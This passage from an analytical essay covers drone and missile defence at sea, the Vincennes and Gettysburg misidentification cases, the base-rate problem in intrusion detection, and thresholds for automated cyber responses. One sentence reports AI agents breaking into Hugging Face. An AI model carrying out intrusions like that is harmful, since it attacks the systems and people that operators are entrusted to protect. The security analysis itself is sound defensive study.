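The Houthis began launching drones and missiles over the Red Sea in October 2023, and soon used them against ships. The destroyer *Carney* engaged their weapons 51 times in a deployment of almost eight months, according to *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024). That total includes both drones and missiles, which give a crew very different amounts of time to respond. On 16 December 2023, *Carney* shot down 14 drones in an attack that involved no missiles. The US military called this a "drone wave", and European Security & Defence infers that the drones arrived in bulk without coordinating their movements as a swarm would.

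Ten days later the destroyer *Laboon* and fighter jets from the carrier *Eisenhower* shot down twelve one-way attack drones, three anti-ship ballistic missiles and two land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours. Seventeen weapons arriving together would overwhelm the gun in the example, but these came at an average of one every 35 minutes. Some may well have arrived in clusters, so a day's total is a poor measure of how hard-pressed a crew was at any moment, and Bahtic's total for *Spruance* covers a twelve-month deployment.

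The shortest reaction times officers have described are for missiles. *Carney*'s commander, Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that the response to an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time the crew had to detect the missile, judge whether it was heading for them and within range of their weapons, and make sure no sailors were on deck. BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* (2024) reports that the British destroyer's crew had two minutes from the first warning shout to deal with a missile flying at more than three times the speed of sound. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Robertson seems to be timing the crew's own steps and the BBC the whole period after the alarm. Neither figure should be used for drones, which are much slower. At 50 metres a second, a drone covers only 1 km in 20 seconds.

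The best-known close call also involved a missile. On 30 January 2024, *Gravely*'s Phalanx gun stopped a cruise missile about a mile from the ship. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reports that this was the gun's first use in the conflict. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km an hour for such missiles, which puts this one five or six seconds from the ship. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials' remarks to CNN that appear in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At the same speed, a missile eight miles away would be about 42 seconds from the ship.

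More than half a minute had therefore passed, and the Navy has not explained how that time was used. A defence official refused to tell The War Zone how the ship shot the missile down. Another denied that the Houthis' attacks had become more sophisticated, according to Ziezulewicz. If they had not, the most likely explanations are that the crew detected the missile late, decided late, or fired at it further out and missed. Each would need a different remedy, and a faster decision would help only if the crew had decided late. The US command did not say whether the missile was meant for *Gravely*, but a Houthi spokesman confirmed an attempted attack on the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Report Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*. The same account says that *Diamond* had shot down seven drones on 9 January 2024, including one that came close enough for the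 ship's guns.

A crew may deliberately let a drone come within that range to save missiles. Robertson says his crew learned to use *Carney*'s five-inch gun on some targets because the ship had a limited supply of missiles and the targets had become predictable enough. A gun has a shorter range than a missile, so relying on it leaves the crew less time to stop the drone. That is reasonable when one slow drone is approaching but risky when others may follow it.

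By January 2025 the Houthis had still not hit an American warship, although the former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz he considered this "lucky". He pointed to radar breakdowns and inexperienced sailors, either of which would leave a ship less time to respond. The record is good evidence that well-equipped destroyers can cope with waves of drones spread over hours, but weaker evidence that they could cope with dozens arriving within a minute.

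### Explosive boats in the Black Sea

Against warships, Ukraine has had more success with the slowest attackers in the table. On 29 October 2022 it sent aerial and surface drones together against Russia's Black Sea Fleet in the harbour of Sevastopol. Russia's defence ministry counted nine aircraft and seven boats and acknowledged minor damage to a minesweeper. On 24 May 2023 three boats attacked the Russian intelligence ship *Ivan Khurs* in open water. The ministry said the ship's weapons had destroyed all three, but video filmed from one of the boats and soon posted online shows that boat closing in on the ship's hull.

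Ukraine's military intelligence agency says its drone boats sank three Russian warships in early 2024: the missile corvette *Ivanovets* on the night of 31 January, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* on 14 February and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* on 5 March. The agency's video of the first attack, filmed from the boats, shows several of them reaching the *Ivanovets* one after another.

The boats' speed cannot explain these losses. A gun that can hit targets between 2,000 and 300 metres away has 85 seconds to fire at a boat moving at 20 metres a second, two and a half times as long as it has for the drone. But the boats attacked at night and sat low in the water, so the crews probably saw them late. A boat can also swerve, and may keep going after several hits. If the gun needs 20 seconds to stop each boat instead of 6, it can stop only four in that time. The Russian ships also had different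 sensors, weapons and crews from the American destroyers in the Red Sea, so the two records don't show how an American ship would fare against the same boats.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, exposed ships to drones, missiles and small boats in the narrow Strait of Hormuz, where they are always near a coast. On 4 May the destroyers *Truxtun* and *Mason* came under missile and drone fire as they passed through, while small craft tried to interfere with them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Attacked Two US Navy Destroyers During First Day of Project Freedom* (2026). Other air defences in the area helped to protect them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that his forces had defeated every threat and that helicopters had sunk six boats. Michigan Public's *The U.S. fights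 to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) also quotes him as saying that commanders on the scene had all the authority they needed to defend their own units and commercial shipping. This meant they did not have to lose time asking a distant headquarters for permission.

Three days later, on 7 May, Iran attacked *Truxtun*, *Mason* and a third destroyer, *Rafael Peralta*, on their way out. CENTCOM (2026) says the attack involved multiple missiles, drones and small boats. Iran's Revolutionary Guard describes the weapons as ballistic missiles, anti-ship cruise missiles and explosive drones, according to Chouiref (2026). The two sides disagree about who started the fight and how it ended. The Guard claims the destroyers suffered "significant damage" and retreated. The US military says Iran hit none of them, according to *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler,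 2026).

Both accounts come from parties to the fight, and neither side's record is fully reliable. Iran announced a hit on the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on 1 March, which CENTCOM called a lie. Long War Journal's *Iran claims strike on US warship as US attempts to reopen* (2026) treats the claim as part of a pattern of false ones. A *New York Times* report, summarised in UA.News' *In the Strait of Hormuz, hostilities between the U.S. and Iran*, found that military losses were greater than the Pentagon had disclosed. The American account of 7 May still seems more likely, because serious damage to a destroyer would be hard to hide for long, but none of the sources here independently confirms it.

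US officials told CBS News, in a report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, that the defence lasted several hours. The ships fired their five-inch guns and close-in weapons, gun teams on deck shot at the boats, and Apache helicopters fired missiles and machine guns. If the officials are right, some of the attackers came within a few kilometres, though these may have been boats rather than drones. Neither side has said how many drones attacked or when the ships first detected them, so outsiders cannot work out how much time the crews had.

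Some later attacks on warships in the strait did not involve drones. In September, Iran twice aimed ballistic missiles at a Navy ship within two days, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026). American forces have had a good deal of time to respond to surface drones when they saw them early. On 29 November they watched the Revolutionary Guard launch an uncrewed boat carrying sea mines, and an aircraft destroyed it before it could lay any, as Eurasia Review's *CENTCOM Forces Destroy Iranian Sea Drone In Strait Of Hormuz* reports. Schuler's *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (2026) reports that they had destroyed a second such boat by 4 December. The defenders also had longer to act because these boats were trying to lay mines rather than racing towards a ship.

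### Why merchant ships depend on escorts

A tanker's crew may see a drone as early as a destroyer's crew would and still be unable to stop it, however much time they have. Merchant ships carry radar for avoiding collisions but normally have no interceptor missiles, automatic guns or combat system to direct them. The crew can turn the ship, call for help and take shelter.

An escort can defend a ship against a drone only if it is close enough or its weapons reach far enough. On 13 December 2023 the tanker *Ardmore Encounter* sent a mayday call while Houthi forces were attacking it, first with small boats whose crews tried to board. CENTCOM (2023) says the destroyer *Mason* was responding to the call. A destroyer at 30 knots needs more than 20 minutes to cover 20 km, and in that time a drone at 50 metres a second could fly over 60 km. A destroyer that far away may arrive in time to drive off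 boarders, but a drone already on its way will reach the ship first unless the destroyer can shoot it down from a distance.

Even then, an escort has less time to protect another ship than to protect itself. Suppose a destroyer with a 16-metre antenna is 10 km from a tanker, and a low missile approaches the tanker from the far side. The destroyer's radar first detects the missile at 26 km, when it is 16 km from the tanker. The crew have 54 seconds to save the tanker, compared with 89 if the missile were aimed at the destroyer. With a low drone, they have about five minutes to save the tanker. The gun in the earlier example cannot help in either case, because it reaches only 2 km. Protecting a spread-out group of merchant ships therefore takes interceptor missiles, aircraft, or several escorts.

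Escorts seem to have helped. Cooper said that no drone or missile had hit any of the 1,200 merchant ships that passed through the region in about the first ten days of Operation Prosperity Guardian, the international mission to protect Red Sea shipping. Fortune's *US forces kill Houthi rebels attacking Maersk container ship Red Sea* (2023), which carries his remarks, adds that one ship had by then reported a strike. In June 2026, American forces shot down every drone in an attack on merchant ships in Hormuz, according to a CENTCOM statement in Kyiv Post. By December they were intercepting about ten drones a day, UA.News reports, and running short of some of the air-to-air missiles they used.

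Iran struck 11 ships in July and 12 in August despite American protection, according to a *New York Times* analysis in Oman Observer's *Attacks keep the Strait of Hormuz in a lethal stalemate*. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a US-led body that advises shipping, counted 17 tankers struck between early November and the start of December, according to International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Many of these strikes cannot be counted as drone attacks because witnesses could say only that an unknown projectile had hit the ship.

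Attacks over six days in November give a rough idea of the risk. Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise* reports that seven tankers were struck between 16 and 21 November, while US-assisted passages averaged 27 a day in the first half of that period and 38 in the second, or about 195 in total. If all seven tankers had American help, which the figures don't show, attackers hit roughly one assisted ship in 28. The true number of attacks may be higher because some owners hesitate to report them. A warship's captain might accept that risk for a single passage, but it is harder for a tanker's owner to accept because the ship faces it on every voyage and the crew cannot shoot back.

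## Telling an attack from harmless activity

An escort's crew can protect a tanker only if they can tell which objects on their screens are attacking it, and most of those objects are harmless. The imbalance is far greater on a computer network, which may record fifty thousand ordinary events for every one that belongs to an intrusion. Classification, the second step of the decision loop, therefore means finding a few attacks among many things that resemble them. How often classification goes wrong depends on both how rare attacks are and how good the detector is.

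### Why most alarms are false

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considers a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes 20 malicious records and 999,980 harmless ones.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the malicious records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 20 correct alarms a day and 1,000 false ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

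19.8 / (19.8 + 999.98) ≈ 2%

If the detector wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless records, it raises ten false alarms a day, and about two thirds of its alarms are correct.

Both results follow from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of an intrusion (I) once an alarm (A) has sounded:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

P(I) is the base rate, the share of all records that are malicious, which is 0.00002 here. P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false alarm rate. Because nearly all records are harmless, the result depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Axelsson calculates that when this rate is 0.001%, a detector that catches every malicious record is right in 66% of its alarms, and one that catches only 70% is right in 58%. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of forgetting the base rate and expecting a detector that is 99% accurate to be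 right in 99% of its alarms.

Axelsson expected attacks to make up a smaller share of all records as faster computers logged more. AI agents may reverse this in some cases because they take so many actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged roughly 3,900 recorded actions a day. If an intruder left that many malicious records among the office's million, about 80% of alarms would be correct even with the detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless records. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and takes ten careful actions is as hard to find as before.

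Axelsson also considered how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. He found no experiments on this, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. Software that isolates a computer after every alarm works whether or not staff trust it, but with the weaker detector it could needlessly interrupt people's work a thousand times a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting time, which is one way to set the threshold for acting.

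### Signatures, anomalies and combined evidence

Signature detection checks each file or message for the signatures of known attacks, such as a particular sequence of bytes. It is quick, and it raises few false alarms if the signatures are specific, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection records how each user or computer normally behaves and flags departures from that. It can catch a new attack, or a thief using a valid password. It will also flag harmless activity, such as an accountant working through the night before a tax deadline, and such false alarms are common because unusual behaviour is much more common than malicious behaviour.

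As early as 1988, researchers suggested that defenders combine the two methods. The gain is easiest to see with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a record in Axelsson's office is malicious are about 1 to 50,000. An alarm from the detector that wrongly flags 0.1% multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990, to about 1 to 50. In an invented example, a separate check flags 90% of malicious records and 1% of harmless ones. If it also raises an alarm, the odds are multiplied by 90, to nearly 2 to 1. Requiring both alarms still catches 89% of malicious records and leaves only about ten false alarms a day.

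This multiplication is valid only if harmless events that trigger the first check are no more likely than other harmless events to trigger the second. A nightly backup might well trigger both, because it reads thousands of files and copies them to another machine. If half of the first check's false alarms also trigger the second, 500 false alarms a day remain, and only about 3% of alarms are correct.

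Software can also judge larger units than single records, such as each user's whole day of activity. Axelsson's office has about two dozen users. If intruders take over two of 24 accounts, one case in twelve is malicious. Software that catches 99% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 5% of honest users would then be right in about 64% of its alarms, even though its false alarm rate is fifty times that of the weaker detector. But a verdict at the end of the day comes too late to stop a thief who takes data five minutes after finding a key.

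Good results on benchmark data may not carry over to a real network, partly because the base rate differs. If one record in ten of the test data is malicious, the detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless records is right in 99% of its alarms. In Axelsson's office it is right in 2%. Real traffic also contains harmless oddities that the test data may lack. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) return to Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a review of detectors that don't rely on signatures. They want researchers to analyse false alarms as closely as correct detections. A company can learn its false alarm rate only by running a detector on its own traffic, preferably for some weeks before letting it disconnect anything.

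### From a radar echo to a track

A ship's crew deal with dozens of objects, while a network's defenders deal with a million records, but both have to pick out the few that matter. A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes, and its computer has to discard those from waves, rain, birds and land, which radar engineers call clutter. One method uses the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency caused by an object moving towards or away from the radar. A fast jet flying towards the ship changes the frequency far more than a wave does. A slow drone flying across the radar's line of sight hardly changes it, so a filter strict enough to remove the waves may also remove the drone.

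The computer starts a track when several echoes fit the path of a single moving object. If the radar scans each patch of sky every four seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 200 metres between scans, and a jet flying at 250 metres a second moves a kilometre. The computer predicts where the object should be next and accepts an echo close to that point. If two aircraft cross, it may attach an echo to the wrong track. If the radar loses a jet for a minute, the jet can reappear anywhere within 15 km of its last known position. The computer may then treat it as a new object and lose whatever the crew had learned about its identity.

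Speed and height narrow down what an object could be. Nothing civilian flies at 290 metres a second five metres above the sea, so a track like that is almost certainly a missile. A drone at 50 metres a second is harder to identify, because many light propeller aircraft and helicopters fly at about the same speed. The strength of the radar echo isn't enough to tell them apart, since it depends on an aircraft's shape and its angle to the radar as well as its size. Not every drone is hostile, either. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship targeted an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, and that its missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

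Crewed aircraft can also resemble weapons. A jet returning to an aircraft carrier has to fly towards the ships and descend, as some anti-ship missiles do. A camera could show the difference, but only in clear air and at short range, when a missile may be seconds away.

### Friends, unknowns and shared labels

Crews use identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognise friendly aircraft they cannot see. The ship transmits a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, whose four-digit code helps air traffic controllers tell aircraft apart. Mode II is for military aircraft, and Mode 5 is a newer, encrypted mode that only friendly forces can answer. Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a cruiser's missile system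 automatically sends a Mode 5 question before any shot and will not fire if it receives a valid reply.

A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, and how much weaker depends on how well the equipment works. Suppose that, of 100 aircraft and missiles approaching a group of ships, 90 are friendly and 10 are hostile. If 1% of friends fail to reply, about one friend and all ten attackers stay silent, so a silent object has a 92% chance of being hostile. If a fault hides half the friendly replies, 45 friends stay silent, and the chance falls to 18%. A crew who don't know about the fault will still treat a silent object as 92% likely to be hostile.

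Shared data links give the crew another way to recognise friends. On Link 16, the network that connects American and allied forces, each aircraft broadcasts its own position and identity. Ships also pass tracks to one another, so one crew can see what another ship's radar has found. The receiving ship gets a position and a label such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile", but seldom the evidence for the label. If one crew wrongly enters "hostile", officers on other ships may see the label and mistake that crew's judgement for agreement among several crews.

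Such errors can spread without a computer network. U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes how more than 5,000 guns on ships and on shore fired at 144 American transport planes during the invasion of Sicily in the Second World War, because the gunners mistook them for raiders. Once the gunners had decided that the planes were hostile, they also misread evidence that should have corrected them. When they saw American soldiers' parachutes, they suspected mines and shot at those too. The gunners destroyed 23 planes.

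### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the radar data and the operators' keystrokes, so investigators could compare the aircraft's actual path with what the crew remembered. The times and distances in the table are approximate and come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A nautical mile is 1.85 km.

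| Local time | Distance from the ship | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles | Takes off and begins to climb, replying in Mode III | Detect it and soon class it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 10:20 | Closing | Still replies only in Mode III | See a brief Mode II reply that they associate with Iran's F-14 fighters, and report an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 28 nautical miles | Doesn't answer warnings | Tell their commander that they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; he agrees but wants another warning first |
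| 10:22 | 20 nautical miles | Climbs through 10,000 feet | Aim a fire-control radar at it, but the captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 to 16 nautical miles | Keeps climbing | Hear an operator report that it is descending |
| 10:24 | About 10 nautical miles | Passes 13,000 feet | Fire two missiles, which hit it 8 miles from the ship |

The radar worked, and the tapes show that the airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. The Mode II reply was misleading, but it may have been a real signal from a military aircraft on the ground near Bandar Abbas. To query an aircraft by IFF, the operator had to set a distance on his console, and that setting didn't follow the aircraft as it moved. He had set it to the area around the city, and atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. The investigators considered this explanation plausible but couldn't prove it.

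The displays made the error about height harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not show an aircraft's height as it changed. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an officer had to compare successive numbers on a smaller console readout. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended a way of showing this on the large screens. The voice circuits were also overloaded, and the operators did not always follow the procedures for using them.

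Training and the arrangement of the team also contributed. The Navy had sent *Vincennes* to the Gulf at short notice, so the ship missed two exercises that normally prepared crews for the region. The captain, Will Rogers, had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him. An inexperienced officer took over coordinating air defence, which removed a check on the operators' reports.

The worst failure of judgement concerned the aircraft's height. The operator who kept reporting that it was descending had a readout that showed it climbing. The air-defence officer beside Rogers passed the reports on without checking his own readout. Two medical specialists suggested that the operator was so sure he was watching an attacking fighter that he rejected information that did not fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what his team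 told him. Rogers, not a machine, decided to fire, and he turned the key. The close-in gun was set to automatic but was under an order to hold fire.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent was likely to have changed the outcome. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat anyway, because it was unidentified, was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and was not answering. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report that the aircraft was diving towards the ship "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more convincing. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing, because he had no electronic evidence that it was a fighter, and he gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of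 a descent. A correct report of a steady climb might have persuaded him to wait again.

Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), disputes that stress was the main cause. Her statistical analysis supports Rogers' argument that a problem with track numbers and the presence of another aircraft confused the crew. Someone who looked up the wrong number could have accurately reported that a different aircraft was descending. This would explain why several people believed the airliner was descending when it never did, but not why the air-defence officer failed to look at his readout. The dispute matters because training might help crews cope with stress, but to prevent confusion over track numbers, engineers would have to change how the system handles them.

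The crew's experience also gave them a poor idea of how common civilian flights were. In the month before the incident, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A challenged aircraft was therefore very likely to be military, but ships probably challenged mostly aircraft that already looked suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre in one week that July, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the incident. Flight 655 was on the airline schedule the ships had received, though it took off 27 minutes late.

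The crew of the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before *Vincennes* fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, but their judgement did not reach Rogers in time. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. It had actually been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

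### The *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

Unlike *Vincennes*, whose radar had worked well, the cruiser *Gettysburg* had faulty equipment in December 2024. *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December (GMT), American aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired drones and missiles at the ships sooner than the crew expected. The Navy then reassigned some of the American jets to defend the ships. The change surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who raised concerns with his superiors, according to Marine Corps Times.

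Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults, which the Navy later found on other ships. While the jets were returning to *Truman*, a new shift took over in *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre, the room where the crew track aircraft. The Washington Times (2025) reports that nobody had told the new operators about the IFF fault, so they saw the jets as unknown contacts. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and they restored it only shortly before they fired, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

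The crew's belief that all friendly aircraft had already landed did more damage than any single fault, because it changed the base rate. In the calculation above, silence is weak evidence of hostility because most approaching aircraft are friendly. A crew that thinks no friendly aircraft are left in the air will see every new track as an attacker and have no reason to wonder whether the IFF is working. This crew identified a returning F/A-18 as an anti-ship cruise missile.

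Hodges ordered the shot at about 11:25 pm. The two aviators in the jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. *Gettysburg* fired at a second F/A-18 within about a minute, and that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The crew targeted a third jet but did not fire. By then someone on the radio had told the ship to stop shooting, and a military lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile. The officer supervising the battle for the group still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Checking the result, the fifth step of the loop, had produced the right information, but that information did not reach the people choosing the next target.

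The Navy found that the decision to fire was wrong, given everything Hodges could have known. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Navy investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses training instead. *Gettysburg* had sailed with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew did not challenge one another's mistakes forcefully enough. The summary doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, which is misleading because the failure had technical causes as well as human ones.

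Eyer's account, written before the Navy released its report, describes how the warnings may have been lost. He says that one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it a missile. Another operator had recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer system. Eyer relies on unnamed sources, and press accounts of the investigation contain no official confirmation of these details. The investigation does support him on the IFF faults, the Link 16 problems and the reduced radar coverage, which makes the rest more credible. If he is right, people on board correctly identified the jet twice, and spoken warnings might have got that information to the captain.

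### Would more automation have helped?

A computer reading the altitude directly from the track on *Vincennes* could not have wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. The system had also received only Mode III replies to its own IFF queries, so a program that ignored the operator's console would have had no reason to call the aircraft an F-14. But Mode III did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and had sometimes followed airline routes. A program that treated any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship as hostile would still have classed it as a threat. If engineers had also programmed it to follow the plan the crew gave their commander, it would have fired when the aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers held his fire at that point, so full automation could have destroyed the airliner a minute or two sooner.

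More automatic firing would have been no better on *Gettysburg*. The missile system already had a safeguard against firing on friendly aircraft, but that safeguard depended on Mode 5 replies, and the IFF was faulty. A program that classified aircraft from the same incomplete data would probably have made the same error, and it might have fired at the third jet as well.

Automation would have been more useful for checking people and equipment than for firing. On *Vincennes*, software could have warned the captain that an aircraft he believed was descending had climbed several thousand feet. On *Gettysburg*, it could have compared the number of jets that had taken off from the carrier with the number that had landed. If 20 had left and 17 were back, it could have warned the crew that three friendly jets were still in the air, which would have undermined the belief that every unknown aircraft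 was an enemy. Software could also have measured how often known friendly aircraft responded to IFF queries and warned the crew when the rate fell. All these checks would leave the decision with the captain. However, counting the returning jets would have required a working link to the carrier, and the links were among the things that failed that night.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Both were necessary because IFF replies had been lost and the crew had not spoken up.

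### When the attacker plants the evidence

Nobody deliberately tried to mislead either crew about these aircraft, but an enemy can make an attack look harmless or a harmless object look like an attack. On a network, an intruder can stay close to a user's normal behaviour, or change that behaviour gradually until an anomaly detector classifies it as normal. Axelsson recalls an old way to defeat a burglar alarm, which is to approach while the building is in normal use. Guards are used to false alarms then, so they pay less attention to anyone who sets one off.

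At sea, a military aircraft can follow an airline route, and a decoy can return the same radar echo as a missile. Encryption makes it very hard to forge a friendly Mode 5 identification reply, but an enemy can jam the signals so that replies from friends don't get through. An enemy can therefore make a friend look unknown more easily than it can pass as a friend, and a crew that fires at every unknown contact may fire on its own side.

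Defenders can make deception harder by requiring several kinds of evidence to agree, such as a radar track, radio emissions and a camera image, each of which an attacker would have to fake separately. But waiting for all of them takes time. If a camera can identify a drone only within 3 km, a crew that waits for the camera image has one minute left before the drone hits the ship.

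## How automated cyber defences choose and carry out a response

Network defenders can often act on weaker evidence than a ship's crew because they can usually undo a mistake. How strong the evidence must be depends on what the response interrupts and how long it takes to undo.

### From blocking a connection to patching a program

The table lists common responses, roughly from the least disruptive to the most.

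| Response | What it interrupts | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Traffic between two addresses | Delete the blocking rule |
| End a session | One user's current log-in | The user logs in again, perhaps without unsaved work |
| Disable an account | Everything one person or program does on the network | Restore the account, usually with a new password |
| Isolate a computer | All work that depends on that machine | Reconnect it |
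| Cut off a network segment | Every user and service in that part of the network | Reopen it and restart whatever failed in the meantime |
| Patch running software | The program while it restarts, and afterwards if the patch is faulty | Reinstall the old version, which brings back the flaw |

Which response is more disruptive depends on the target. Disabling the account that runs a company's nightly backups may do more harm than isolating an intern's laptop. Milder responses also leave an intruder more options. An intruder with a stolen password can log in again after a session is ended, and blocking one address hardly slows an intruder who has ten. Staff can also wipe a computer and restore it from a clean copy. That removes most malicious software, but it destroys any work since the last backup and often the evidence of how the intruder got in.

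Patching comes last because it changes the program itself, whereas the other responses only restrict who can use or reach it. A bad patch can corrupt data, and reinstalling the old version won't repair the data.

### How sure the defender must be

Let p be the probability that an attack is really under way. C_false is the cost of responding when there is no attack. C_wait is the cost of inaction, meaning the extra loss if there is an attack and nobody responds. On average, responding costs (1 − p) × C_false and waiting costs p × C_wait. Responding is therefore cheaper when

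p > C_false / (C_false + C_wait)

In an invented example, isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, while leaving an intruder on it costs $20,000, so the threshold is 200/20,200, or about 1%. In another, a day of mistakenly isolating a hospital server with medication records costs $300,000 in cancelled treatment and extra staff, while leaving an intruder on it costs $700,000, so the threshold is 30%. Alarms from the weaker detector in Axelsson's office are right about 2% of the time, so they would justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

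A hospital has to decide how bad a day of delayed treatment is compared with an intrusion, which may also delay treatment. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the hospital doesn't need exact figures for either.

If an analyst will look at the alarm within ten minutes, the cost of inaction covers only the harm an intruder could do in that time, say $100,000. If a mistaken isolation still takes a day to undo, the threshold rises to 300/400, or 75%, and the software should usually wait for the analyst. If the analyst can reconnect the server at once, a mistake might cost only $20,000, and the threshold falls to 17%. Making a response easier to undo therefore lets software act on weaker evidence.

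The rule compares one response with doing nothing, but a milder response is often available. Suppose that disabling one suspicious account on the hospital server costs $5,000 if the alarm is false and prevents half the loss if it is real. At a 10% chance of an attack, and without the analyst, doing nothing costs $70,000 on average, isolating the server costs $270,000 and disabling the account costs $39,500. Disabling the account remains the cheapest choice until the chance of an attack reaches about 46%, so the threshold for isolating the server rises from 30% to that level.

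### Fixed playbooks

A playbook is a list of responses that engineers write in advance for a particular kind of alarm. For the file server that starts logging in to forty machines, the playbook might begin when the detector reports stolen passwords. The software looks up what the server does and whether the company allows the software to isolate it automatically. It then cuts the server's connections, disables the account that started the program, searches other machines for the same program and alerts an analyst. If the server is on a protected list, the software only alerts the analyst.

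Companies already run playbooks that isolate or wipe machines without anyone's approval, according to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026). Rice and colleagues know of no defender in live use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

Playbooks are popular because they run quickly and an engineer can read one and predict what it will do. But each playbook contains a threshold that somebody chose, often without working out the consequences, and the threshold stays the same when the consequences change. For example, isolating a payroll server does more harm on payday than a week later. A simple playbook also treats each alarm separately, so ten weak signs of the same intrusion may never trigger it.

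### Learning when to act

A program can instead keep a running estimate of the chance that an intrusion is under way, and act when that estimate is high enough. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) expressed the choice of when to act as a mathematical problem. Optimal stopping is the theory of when to end a process whose future is uncertain, such as waiting for a better offer on a house. In their model, each "stop" is a defensive action, and the defender can take only a limited number.

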